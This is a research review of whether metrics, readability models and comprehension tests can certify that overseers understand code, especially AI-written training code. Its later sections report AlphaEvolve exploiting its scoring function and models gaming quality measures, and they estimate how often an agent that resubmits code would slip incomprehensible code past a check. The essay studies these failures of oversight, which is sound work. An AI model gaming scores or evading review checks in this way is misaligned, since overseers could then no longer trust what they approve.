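Muñoz Barón and colleagues call Cognitive Complexity the first validated metric based only on code that reflects some aspects of understandability. Its correlation of 0.54 with comprehension time is not comparable to the 0.11 that Scalabrino's group found for its best metric, although they contrast the two, because the 0.54 is on Pearson's scale and the 0.11 is a Kendall's tau. The usual conversion, r = sin(πτ/2), turns 0.54 into a tau of about 0.36.

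More importantly, Scalabrino's group correlated metrics with the results of individual readers, while the meta-analysis used averages, which cancel out much of the difference between one reader and another. Suppose that 10% of the variation in individual results comes from the code and the rest from the readers and chance. By a standard formula, if k people read each snippet, the share of the variation in their averages that comes from the code is

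0.1k / (1 + 0.1(k − 1))

For nine readers this is 0.9 / 1.8, or 50%. A metric that measured the code's difficulty perfectly would then correlate at √0.1 ≈ 0.32 with individual results and √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the averages. So a metric can be quite good at identifying code that most people are slow to understand and still be nearly useless for predicting how one overseer will do.

The meta-analysis also provides no basis for the limits that code-checking tools apply. Nearly all the snippets had low scores, and only two of the ten experiments included any snippet that scored above 15, the default limit in SonarSource's own tool. Muñoz Barón and colleagues therefore recommend keeping scores low but don't propose a threshold.

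### Is the new metric better than counting lines?

A correlation with time would be less impressive if a line count did equally well. Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) tested this on the same ten datasets in *An Empirical Evaluation of the "Cognitive Complexity" Measure as a Predictor of Code Understandability*. For each metric, they trained a model to predict an outcome for one snippet from the results for all the others. They then compared the models' errors.

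On Scalabrino's methods, the average error in predicted time was 50% of the mean time with Cognitive Complexity, 52% with lines of code and 65% with cyclomatic complexity. For the share of correct answers, the errors were 30%, 32% and 31%. Cognitive Complexity and lines of code differed negligibly in 20 of 29 comparisons. Cognitive Complexity did better in four and lines of code in five. Adding Cognitive Complexity to models that already used older metrics made no appreciable difference.

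This suggests that much of Cognitive Complexity's correlation with time reflects the length of the code, so a team that already measures function length would learn little about reading time by adding the newer metric. The finding is consistent with the meta-analysis, which didn't compare Cognitive Complexity with other metrics.

For *Does Cyclomatic or Cognitive Complexity Better Represents Code Understandability?*, Lenarduzzi, Kilamo and Janes (2023) asked 216 junior developers, all students with at least a year of work experience, to rate how hard 12 Java classes were to understand. They found that the ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the newer metric, Cognitive Complexity (Spearman's correlation 0.47), than with cyclomatic complexity (0.36).

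Nobody tested whether these developers had understood the classes, so the result concerns only perceived understanding. The study also used just 12 classes, and recruiting more raters cannot make up for having so few. One class had a cyclomatic complexity of 110 and a Cognitive Complexity of 0, which can happen when a class contains many tiny functions. A few unusual classes like that could determine which metric performs best. The paper also says that developers found the less complex classes easy, but its table of ratings shows 92 people calling one of the simplest classes "very hard". The labels in the table are probably reversed, but the inconsistency makes the direction of the result less certain.

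### A result that did not replicate

Most of these experiments used questions or ratings, but two related ones had people repair real code. In *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) gave three master's students faulty methods from two Java libraries that process data files. The students had to find each fault, fix it and run tests to check the fix. The faults were trivial to fix once found, so the researchers used the total time as a measure of understanding.

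All three students fixed every method they were given, taking 28 minutes on average. Models based on a single metric predicted these times with an average error between 27% and 32%. Cyclomatic complexity had the lowest error, while Cognitive Complexity and lines of code both had errors of 31%. Combining metrics didn't improve the predictions. The researchers concluded that understandability is related to code structure, but not closely enough for accurate predictions.

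The relation may be even weaker, because the metrics may have predicted the times only slightly better than guessing the average would. The models' errors ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 minutes. The times had a standard deviation of 11.8 minutes, so if they followed a bell curve, always guessing the average would give an error of about 9.4 minutes. A single task that took 77 minutes inflates the standard deviation, so the real error from guessing was probably lower.

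Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues repeated the experiment in Cyprus with seven bachelor's students (*A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, 2025). They found no correlation between any of the metrics and the time students took. Their best models, which used two metrics each, had average errors of 42% and 48%, counting only completed tasks. Many attempts failed, and on eight of the methods given to more than one student, only one student succeeded. When several students fixed the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest.

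Kapitsaki and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the readers' skills, which were similar among the three master's students but varied among the seven bachelor's students. That variation could have hidden any effect of the code. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and had no separate measure of skill. Even the supposedly similar students could differ a lot, since one took 77 minutes on a method that took another 30. With so few readers, chance could also explain why the results disagree.

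### How strongly each measure correlates with each outcome

The table lists the main correlations, including some for readability models and language models. The third column shows whether each correlation uses individual results or averages over several readers, because averages usually produce higher correlations. In the table, τ is Kendall's tau, r is Pearson's r and ρ is Spearman's rho.

| Measure | Outcome | Readers | Correlation | Source |
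|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 121 metrics | Time | Individual | τ = 0.11 | Scalabrino and colleagues |
| Best of 121 metrics | Correct answers | Individual | τ = −0.16 | Scalabrino and colleagues |
| Best of 121 metrics | False understanding | Individual | τ = 0.11 | Scalabrino and colleagues |
| Combined metrics | Correct answers | Individual | r = 0.37 | Scalabrino and colleagues |
| Cognitive Complexity | Time | Averaged | r = 0.54 | Muñoz Barón and colleagues |
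| Cognitive Complexity | Correct answers | Averaged | r = −0.13 | Muñoz Barón and colleagues |
| Cognitive Complexity | Ratings of ease | Averaged | r = −0.29 | Muñoz Barón and colleagues |
| Cognitive Complexity | Brain activity (12 snippets) | Averaged | r = 0.00 | Muñoz Barón and colleagues |
| Cognitive Complexity | Ratings of difficulty | Individual | ρ = 0.47 | Lenarduzzi and colleagues |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Ratings of difficulty | Individual | ρ = 0.36 | Lenarduzzi and colleagues |
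| Three-feature readability formula | Readability ratings | Averaged | ρ = 0.32 to 0.75 | Wang and Barr |
| Ratings by GPT-6.1 Sol | Readability ratings | Averaged | ρ = 0.21 to 0.76 | Wang and Barr |
| Perplexity | Difficulty of questions (50 methods) | Averaged | ρ = 0.18 | Rong and colleagues |

The highest figures are for opinions and time. Correct answers are the outcome closest to actual understanding, and the only correlation above 0.2 with them comes from a model that combined many metrics, including the reader's experience, and was trained on other people's results for the same methods.

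### Why the predictions are poor

Some of the weakness comes from noise in the outcomes. On a three-question test, a reader with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly will pass only about 65% of the time, even though their understanding is the same each time. No metric could predict which result will happen. Ratings are noisy too, since people agree only loosely about the same code. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because averaging over many readers removes much of it. In the meta-analysis, Cognitive Complexity had a correlation of 0.54 with average time but only −0.13 with average correctness.

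Experiments also use a narrow range of code, which lowers correlations. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty across all the code in a company, and a researcher picks snippets whose scores vary only half as much. By a standard formula, the correlation falls to about 0.28. This probably affects much of the evidence on Cognitive Complexity, since at least half the snippets scored 4 or lower in nine of the ten experiments. It is a less convincing explanation for Scalabrino's results, because those methods ranged from 0 to 46 on Cognitive Complexity and the researchers chose them to be as varied as possible within a length limit.

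Differences among readers also matter, but in a study by Scalabrino and colleagues they seem to have mattered only about as much as differences among methods. Actual understanding had a variance of 0.13 between readers of the same method and 0.12 between methods for the same reader. Both variances include the same noise, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves a difference of only 0.01. This doesn't fit well with the conclusion of Kapitsaki and colleagues that skill matters much more than code.

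Researchers don't yet know how to measure the differences between readers that affect understanding. Years of Java experience correlated only weakly (0.13) with actual understanding. Adding whether a reader was a student or a professional improved the models' predictions for some outcomes but not others. The interviews suggest that specific knowledge matters more than general experience. One method set up the column types and functions for a particular database's dialect of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The three developers who knew SQL dialects and the method's library understood it quickly, while one with no experience of such dialects took more than twice as long. Scalabrino and colleagues therefore propose measuring what a reader knows about the topics and libraries in the code. A laboratory might estimate this from the files an engineer has worked on, but would still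 have to test whether the estimate predicts understanding.

The last explanation is that most metrics ignore meaning. All three of Scalabrino's questions concerned what names mean or what calls are for, and a count of branches contains no information about either. Other questions might have favoured the structural metrics. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an analysis of exam answers in a beginners' Java course, in which cyclomatic complexity and nesting correlated significantly with how well students traced code, but no metric correlated significantly with how well they explained its purpose. The exam questions were short, so the result might not hold for larger programs, but it fits the idea that structure affects how hard code is to trace more than how hard it is to understand.

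Information about meaning is hard to add to a metric. Several of Scalabrino's 121 metrics were meant to capture it, for example by checking whether a method's name shares words with its body or whether its libraries are popular. None of them correlated strongly with any outcome. A popular library is easier to look up, but its popularity doesn't show whether a particular reader knows what `getCookie(url)` does when there is no cookie.

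Larger experiments with more questions and more varied code would reduce the noise and widen the range of the data, which may well raise the correlations in the table. But a metric such as a branch count would still ignore both the reader's knowledge and the meaning of the code, so better data is unlikely to make it a test of understanding.

### Predicting which of two versions is easier

De Silva and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems by using models that predict which of two snippets people will find easier, rather than how well people will understand a single snippet. Suppose a slow reader takes 200 seconds on function A and 260 on function B, while a quick reader takes 60 and 80. A model that predicts times has to account for why the same function took one reader 200 seconds and the other 60, but a model that compares the two functions only has to learn that B is harder,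 which is true for both readers.

Models that compared two snippets beat simple guessing by a much wider margin than models that scored each snippet separately. Comparison also suits code review, where there is usually an old version and a new one. A tool could warn an overseer when a change makes a function harder to follow. But the training data came from earlier experiments with short Java snippets, and two unrelated snippets often differ far more than two versions of the same function, so the models would need testing on real changes.

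Changing the question helped more than adding another measurement. A verifier tries to prove that code is free of certain errors and issues a warning wherever it can't. Code that is hard for a verifier to analyse might also be hard for people to understand, so the warnings could reveal difficulty that other metrics miss. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) found that adding these warnings did not improve predictions of how understandable code is.

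However, a comparison can't establish that anyone understands the easier version. An AI coding agent might rewrite a function that no overseer can follow. If the new version is slightly easier, it wins the comparison even if still nobody can follow it.

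## How well do people understand code that AI wrote?

Most experiments so far used code that people wrote. Code from an AI system could be harder to understand for two separate reasons. It could be worse code, for example because it is longer or oddly structured. Even if it is as good as human-written code, people could understand it less because they didn't write it. Better code would fix the first problem but might do little about the second.

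### Is the text harder to read?

In a 2022 study, Naser Al Madi had 21 programmers work with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and compared the generated code with code that people had written in pairs. The two were similar in complexity and readability, but eye tracking showed that programmers looked less at the generated code. At the time, Copilot suggested only short pieces of code, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The programmers in Sergeyuk's study also called most of ChatGPT's puzzle solutions readable, but they had no human solutions to compare them with.

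In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half wrote the code themselves with help from a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users had longer JavaScript files, a higher Halstead volume and fewer comments. But they had also finished more of the required features, which takes more code, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the agent's coding style from the effect of finishing more features.

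Within the agent group, users whose files had fewer lines, lower volume and a smaller share of comments did better on questions about their code. This is an exploratory result from 27 people, and the habits that produced long files may also have produced poor understanding. Some users said that comments helped them find where to add a feature, but one of them added that the comments didn't make up for never having fully reviewed the code.

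Professionals have more specific complaints. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations. Most of them also use such agents every day. One said that agents write extremely long functions and keep adding `if` statements to them instead of reorganising the code. Another found the same thousand lines in two places because the agent had left the old implementation beside the new one, so readers had to understand both. A limit on Cognitive Complexity would catch the first problem, and a duplicate-code detector might catch the second.

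People write code with these faults too, and their opinion of code can depend on who they think wrote it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes a participant who argued that human-written code is easier to understand and gave an example from the experiment, but a language model had written that code too. To compare the two fairly, researchers would give people and a current model the same specification, keep only the complete solutions, and not tell readers who wrote each one.

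### Own code, generated code and unseen code

There is better evidence on whether people understand code less when they haven't written it. Oertel and colleagues tested this with 35 students, academics and software developers, using three short programming tasks in Java: removing the last line break from a text, calculating a grade, and calculating an invoice. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant wrote the code for one task alone and produced the code for another with a chatbot. For the remaining task, they only read the description. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.
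2. The researchers ran tests on the participants' code and sent it back for correction if it failed.
3. An experimenter then planted errors, for example by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition. The participants' own code and their generated code got four errors each. The unseen code, which the researchers had prepared in advance, got five.
4. Participants looked for the errors with the task description in front of them but without running the code. Nobody had told them beforehand that this test was coming.

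| | Own code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked lines that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were 20% faster at checking their own code than generated code and found 11% more errors in it (a difference of 8.5 percentage points). The difference in time per error was only narrowly statistically significant. Using the chatbot cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15 and added half a minute of checking. On tasks this small, that makes it worthwhile as long as the extra missed errors don't matter.

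The last column is the most relevant to reviewers and overseers, who usually neither wrote the code nor prompted the model that did. Participants spent much longer looking for errors in unseen code than in code they had generated, but they missed more of them (a third, compared with a fifth) and raised far more false alarms. The fifth error exaggerates the gap in errors found, because participants who had learned to expect four might have stopped there, capping their score at 80%. Time per error has no such cap, and after statistical adjustment it was about 87 seconds for unseen code, 42 for generated code and 33 for code participants wrote themselves. Prompting a model and fitting its answer into a program evidently teaches people something about the code that later reviewers don't learn.

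The test also favours authors in a way that real reviews don't. The experimenter planted errors in code that had already passed the tests, so anyone who remembered the original could spot the change. Participants found 124 of the 140 errors in their own code and said they remembered the original in 59% of those cases, or about 74. In generated code they found 112 of 140 and remembered the original in about 38 cases. The difference in remembered cases, about 36, is larger than the difference in errors found, which is 12. When an AI agent makes a mistake, it is there from the start, so the reviewer has no correct version to remember. People would probably catch fewer of an agent's own mistakes than the first two columns suggest.

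Participants were also confident that they understood the code. Before searching for errors, 33 of them rated their understanding of the code they had produced, and the median was 5 out of 5 for both their own code and the generated code. Eighteen gave both the same rating. Participants who gave higher ratings found errors faster, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But false understanding is common with human-written code and looks just as possible with generated code. Ten participants admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Participants who copied more of the chatbot's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, later took longer to find each error.

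### Agents, new libraries and existing code

People who use a chatbot still have to move the code into place themselves. Balepur and colleagues studied what happens when an agent does that too. After the students built their games, they answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only a few snippets of it. Half the questions tested whether they recognised parts of their code, and the rest tested whether they knew what a snippet was for or what would happen if it changed.

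The agent users did much worse than the chatbot users. The gap was more than 0.8 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means the average chatbot user outscores about 79% of agent users. How well a student's game worked was almost unrelated to how well the student understood it.

Agent users were worse at recalling names, recognising snippets and stating what code was for, but about as good at predicting the effect of a change. An overseer needs to predict the effects of changes more than to recognise function names. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent teaches people how a program behaves but not how its code works.

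The students then had to add new features, this time with only the chatbot to help, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly. A statistical model of the results suggests that two effects cancelled out. Agent users started from better code but understood it less. They knew their understanding was weaker and still preferred the agent.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully tended to understand the code better. Those who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. These groups had only seven and six members, and the careful reviewers had also done better on a quiz about web programming at the start. The careful reviewers still scored below the average for chatbot users.

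In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured what people learn about the tools they use, which is slightly different from how well they understand code that AI wrote. They gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that was new to them. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o for help or for the complete code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing prompts.

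Research code relies heavily on libraries, so engineers who let an AI system handle an unfamiliar library may never learn what they need to know to check the AI's work.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Three of these involved asking for explanations or thinking through the concepts, and their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The other three, which included handing over the whole task, averaged between 24% and 39%. The highest average came from people who let the assistant write the code and then worked on understanding it. There were only 26 AI users across the six patterns, so each average comes from a handful of people. They also chose their own approach, and the more capable or curious ones may have chosen to ask questions.

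In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found no clear loss of understanding when students used Copilot. They had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests, up from 4.2. On questions about the application, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. One student passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

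| Experiment | People | AI model or tool | Subject of the test | Score with AI | Score with less or no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Qwen3-32B chatbot | Errors in code they had produced | 80% | 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | GPT-4.1 agent | Their own website code | Lower by more than 0.8 standard deviations | |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | GPT-4o assistant | A library new to them | 50% | 67% |
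| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | An existing codebase | 48% | 52% (not significant) |

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. With 15 students, Qiao and colleagues could have detected only a large effect. Most of their questions were also about code that the students had not written in either condition, so Copilot made less difference to who wrote the code being tested. But the students already knew the application when they started using Copilot, which should have raised their scores with it. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood code about equally well with and without AI. But those who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain code or apply what they knew to new tasks.

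Qiao and colleagues also found that, when using Copilot, students who understood the application better returned an average of 10.8 times to code they had written, compared with 2.3 times for the others. The students with better understanding spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's replies, while the others spent 24%. These habits may just be how good programmers work, and the study doesn't show that getting weaker programmers to reread their code would help.

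All four experiments used models that are now old, and better models could change the results in either direction. In Oertel's experiment, the chatbot got the grade calculator wrong in all ten of the researchers' trial runs when given only the task description. Participants had to find and fix its mistakes, and five of them said that making errors during programming had taught them where to look later. A current model would probably solve the task at once, so participants would miss that lesson. But Oertel and colleagues point out that its code might also be closer to what the programmer expected and so easier to follow.

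### Explanations and rewrites

An overseer who finds AI-written code hard to follow can ask an AI system to explain it. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested whether this helps. Twenty students read six pieces of Java of about 30 to 70 lines and could use Google's Gemini for three of them. After each piece, they answered four questions without Gemini. They could still see the code but had little time to reread it.

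The researchers measured mental effort with a method from research on distracted driving. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their minds are busier. Reactions were 11.2% slower in the tasks with AI help: 12.7% slower while students were reading and 6.9% slower during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. Yet the students did not report significantly more effort in the tasks with AI help.

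Students understood the code about equally well with AI (an average score of 3.22 out of 4) and without it (3.23). They got full marks on more than half of the tasks, which left little room for improvement, so AI explanations might still help with harder code. Half the students had rarely or never used a language model for programming, and people with more practice might find using AI less of a strain. The researchers left out the periods when students were typing, but students still had to divide their attention between the code on one screen and Gemini on another, so an explanation beside the relevant line might take less effort to use.

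Most of the students said they used the explanations as a guide and checked them against the code, especially when the code was complex. About a quarter mostly read the explanations instead of the code. One of these said the AI's text took longer to read and left out important information. The main danger of explanations for an overseer is that someone who reads only the explanation has checked the AI's account of the code, not the code itself.

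AI help worked better when it changed the code. In the GazeCopilot study, Elfares and colleagues gave 25 people three deliberately messy Java snippets with meaningless names, repeated code and heavy nesting. Participants answered two questions about each snippet, had Copilot rewrite it, and then answered the same questions again. For one snippet, they wrote their own prompt. For another, software generated the prompt from their eye movements, for example by telling Copilot that the developer had shown long fixations and high mental effort. For the remaining one, a fixed prompt described every possible sign of difficulty.

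The average gain, out of a possible 2 points, was 0.56 with participants' own prompts, 1.44 with prompts based on their gaze, and 1.32 with the fixed prompt. Participants understood the rewritten code significantly better with the gaze-based prompts than with either alternative. But the fixed prompt produced almost as large a gain without gaze data, so much of the benefit may have come from a more detailed request. Everyone also read each snippet twice, and no group did so without AI, so the study didn't measure the gain from a second reading alone.

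Both results can be right, because White and colleagues tested explanations of tidy code, while Elfares and colleagues tested rewrites of messy code. A rewrite can remove obstacles such as bad names, but it can't help much if the names are already good and the reader lacks some necessary knowledge. The overseer also has to check the rewrite, because if Copilot changed what the code does while tidying it, a reader could understand the new version perfectly and still be wrong about the old one.

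### Comprehension debt

These experiments lasted a few hours at most. Over months, small gaps in understanding could add up to what programmers have begun to call comprehension debt. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman and defines it as the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and change it. The name plays on "technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. Tests and complexity checks don't measure the team's understanding, so code can pass all of them while the gap grows.

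Ahmad read 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates who built apps in teams over eight weeks. Some students pasted layout files into ChatGPT and used whatever came back. The code worked until they had to change it later in the project, when one student found that they could hardly understand even the simplest syntax. Ahmad also describes a vicious circle in which students turned to AI because they lacked knowledge, couldn't spot its mistakes for the same reason, and had fewer chances to learn because they relied on it. Other students avoided these problems by rewriting generated code until they understood it before adding it to the project.

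The practitioners Lyu and colleagues interviewed describe the same thing on a larger scale. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up" reading them. Another described a growing backlog of changes waiting for review. Unlike many of the students, these professionals often knew they were putting off problems. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt they had no choice except to keep going.

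Teams have two main responses. Some hand maintenance back to the AI by giving it the bug, letting it make the repair, and running the tests again. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build such agents, 54% considered this effective. Lyu and colleagues point out that it avoids the debt without reducing it and makes the team more dependent on AI. The other idea is to keep the specifications, tests and tools rather than the code, and have an AI system regenerate the program when necessary. This appealed to 67% of respondents, though only one interviewee had proposed it. People would then have to understand the specifications and tests well enough to know what they leave out, and each regeneration would make knowledge of the old code less useful.

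Five of the 20 interviewees worked on training the models behind coding agents, so some of this testimony comes from people close to research code. But interviews can't measure how much people understand, and the experiments that tested understanding used games, invoices and web forms. Neither the interviews nor the experiments measured how much of their own training code people at an AI laboratory understand.

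## Could any measure certify research code as understandable to its overseers?

A certificate of understandability would guarantee, with a known error rate, that particular readers can understand particular code well enough for a particular task. For the script that contains the `scale` function, it might read: "Engineers on this team who did not write the script can predict the size of any weight update and will notice a fault that changes it. The test behind this claim passes at most 5% of scripts that such engineers do not understand."

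To write such a statement, someone has to settle five things:

- **Readers.** A result from students, or from engineers who know the codebase, may not hold for the people who will oversee the code.
- **Task.** Approving a training run takes different knowledge from extending the code.
- **Amount of code.** A reader can understand every function in a program and still not know how the functions affect one another.
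- **Pass mark.** Arvan and colleagues argue that one piece of code can be easier to understand than another, but that nobody has defined what a numerical value for comprehensibility would mean. If so, the pass mark has to be a level of performance on the task, such as nine correct predictions out of ten.
- **Error rates.** A test can fail code that readers understand or pass code that they don't. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, have a similar pair of requirements for checking solutions to maths problems. "Completeness" means that the checker accepts correct solutions, and "soundness" means that it rejects incorrect ones, even those designed to fool it.

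The table shows how much of this each kind of measure can supply.

| Measure | Readers | Task | Amount of code | Pass mark | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity metric | None | None | Any | Any number, but arbitrary | Unknown |
| Readability model | The people who supplied the ratings | Giving a rating | Short snippets, less reliably whole classes | A cut-off on the rating scale | Known only for predicting ratings |
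| LLM judge | Whoever the prompt describes, without evidence of a match | Whatever the prompt describes | Whole files | A cut-off that shifts with the prompt | Known only for predicting ratings |
| Reader's own report | The overseer | Any | Whatever the overseer has read | "I understand it" | Measurable by testing the same reader |
| Tested comprehension | The people tested | The task tested | The code tested, or the code it was sampled from | A score on the task | Measurable with enough readers and code |

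Readers' own reports of understanding look better in this table than they should. Their error rate can be measured, but in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment, about 29% of readers' claims to understand a method were wrong. Only a comprehension test could support a certificate, and the certificate would cover only readers, tasks and code like those in the test.

### How many passes would be wrong?

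Suppose that overseers can understand 70% of the functions in a large program. A test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, both on functions they understand and on functions they don't. The 80% is an assumption for illustration, and a generous one for a code metric, since the best combination of metrics in Scalabrino's study was right about 67% of the time. For 1,000 functions, the expected results are:

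| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 700 functions that overseers understand | 560 | 140 |
| 300 functions that they do not | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 620 | 380 |

Of the 620 passes, 60 (9.7%) are wrong. A program made up of 200 passed functions would contain about 19 that its overseers do not understand, and nobody would know which ones.

The share of wrong passes depends on the code as well as the test. If overseers understood only 40% of the functions, 27% of the same test's passes would be wrong. A laboratory therefore can't measure the share on a tidy, familiar library and apply it to experimental code.

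A stricter standard is hard to reach. To get wrong passes down to 1% in the original example, the test would have to pass fewer than 2% of the functions that overseers don't understand while still passing 80% of the ones they do. Requiring each function to pass two tests would bring wrong passes down to 2.6%, but only if the tests made their mistakes independently, and a plausible but false name could easily mislead both.

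### Why research code is harder to certify

Many faults in research code are silent, meaning the program finishes but produces a worse model or a wrong measurement. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that checks PyTorch models before training and tests it on bugs from two earlier collections. One collection had nine silent bugs, including six that no check on the model alone could catch. In one of the six, the program shuffled the inputs and their labels independently, so the model trained on wrong labels. In another, the program never reset a running total of the loss. The other collection had 18 silent training errors, and such a check could not catch 15 of them, including a missing instruction to clear old gradients and data lost in transfers between processors. An overseer who studied only the network's definition would have found nothing wrong with it.

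Even an overseer who reads the right lines may not recognise the fault. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models. The code used the wrong probability ratio to correct for how far the model had moved from an earlier version. The loss still fell, the reward rose and benchmark scores stayed stable, so someone had to compare the code with the correct formula or audit the ratio token by token to find the bug. A reader could correctly predict all of this code's output without knowing that the output is wrong.

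Behaviour also depends on data and settings that are not in the code. If a configuration file sets `limit` to 1,000 instead of 1, `scale` will almost never shrink an update. Some faults appear only in certain configurations. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool for checking training that runs across many processors. When its developers tried different ways of dividing the work in two widely used libraries, they found three new silent bugs, all confirmed by NVIDIA. Faults can also lie below the code an overseer reads, such as the compiler errors that *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) investigates. For systems that call an outside AI model, Lyu and colleagues describe a "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which the provider's update to the model changes the system's behaviour although the team has edited nothing. A certificate would have to list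 the data, settings and software versions it covers, and it would expire when they changed.

Knowing what a training rule computes is also different from knowing why it works. Anyone who can read `scale` can see that the multiplier rises over the first `warmup` steps. The function doesn't show why a slow start helps a network learn, or how many steps are enough. An overseer could answer every question about its output correctly and still not know whether doubling `warmup` is a good idea.

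### Programs found by automated search

This gap can be especially wide when an automated search writes the program. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, and its predecessor FunSearch use language models to propose changes to programs, then build on the versions that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the score usually comes from a user-supplied function and measures how well the program performs. The result is readable code instead of millions of network weights, but readability alone doesn't make it interpretable.

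Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. They measured interpretability with Halstead's effort, which ignores what names mean, and had the search favour programs with low effort as well as accurate predictions. They concluded from the programs, for example, that the stronger language models track their opponents in a more sophisticated way than people do. So the people who ran the search could interpret some of the results, but this is weaker evidence that the programs are understandable than a test on readers who had no part in the search.

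Other claims rest on arguments or opinions. *ResearchEVO* (2026) calls its own system's discoveries "human-interpretable" because the search records changes to a program's logic separately from changes to its structure. It also says that no human can explain why AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a faster way to multiply matrices, is optimal, but this is a rival's description. *EvoMaestro* (2026) reports that users rated their understanding of an evolved program's algorithm at a median of 6 out of 7 with its inspection tool and 5 without it, but these ratings are self-reported.

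Observations suggest that people using AlphaEvolve often don't read the code it writes at all. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The programs could run to over 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians judged them mainly by their scores, the mathematical objects they produced and pictures of those objects. This is sensible in mathematics, where one can often check a result, such as an arrangement of spheres, without knowing how a program found it. A new training rule produces no such object, so the evidence that it works comes from the models it trains, and a silent fault can distort that evidence.

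### What happens when code is optimised for the score

The mathematicians also saw AlphaEvolve exploit its scoring function. In one experiment it created a new type of list and redefined what the list's length meant, which raised the score without solving the problem. Bäuerle and colleagues added an AI critic that looked for known tricks before each run, but new ones still appeared. Readability scores have loopholes that are just as easy to find, such as adding line breaks to raise the score in Posnett's formula.

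*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and concluded that optimising a single automated measure of quality encourages gaming. Some fixes passed the analysis tool's checks but did not satisfy reviewers, and some models trained on such a measure learned to write trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted.

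Kadam then compared techniques using equal compute. One was a feedback loop that repeatedly gave a model the warnings from an analysis tool and asked for fixes. The baseline generated several programs and kept the one that ranked best. The loop beat the baseline only on the number of warnings, and an LLM judge rated the loop's code lower than the baseline's for every model. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the loop lowered the share of correct solutions by up to 9.94 percentage points compared with a single attempt. Kadam found no such loss on newer contest problems, so it may be specific to HumanEval+.

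A coding agent can get incomprehensible code past a test just by revising and resubmitting it. Suppose it rewrites each function that fails the 80% test, for up to ten attempts in total, and the test's errors are independent across attempts. A function that stays incomprehensible has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of passing at least once. In the earlier example, the share of passes that are wrong would rise from 9.7% to about 28%. Error rates measured on code that nobody optimised to pass the test therefore don't apply to code that an agent has revised until it passed.

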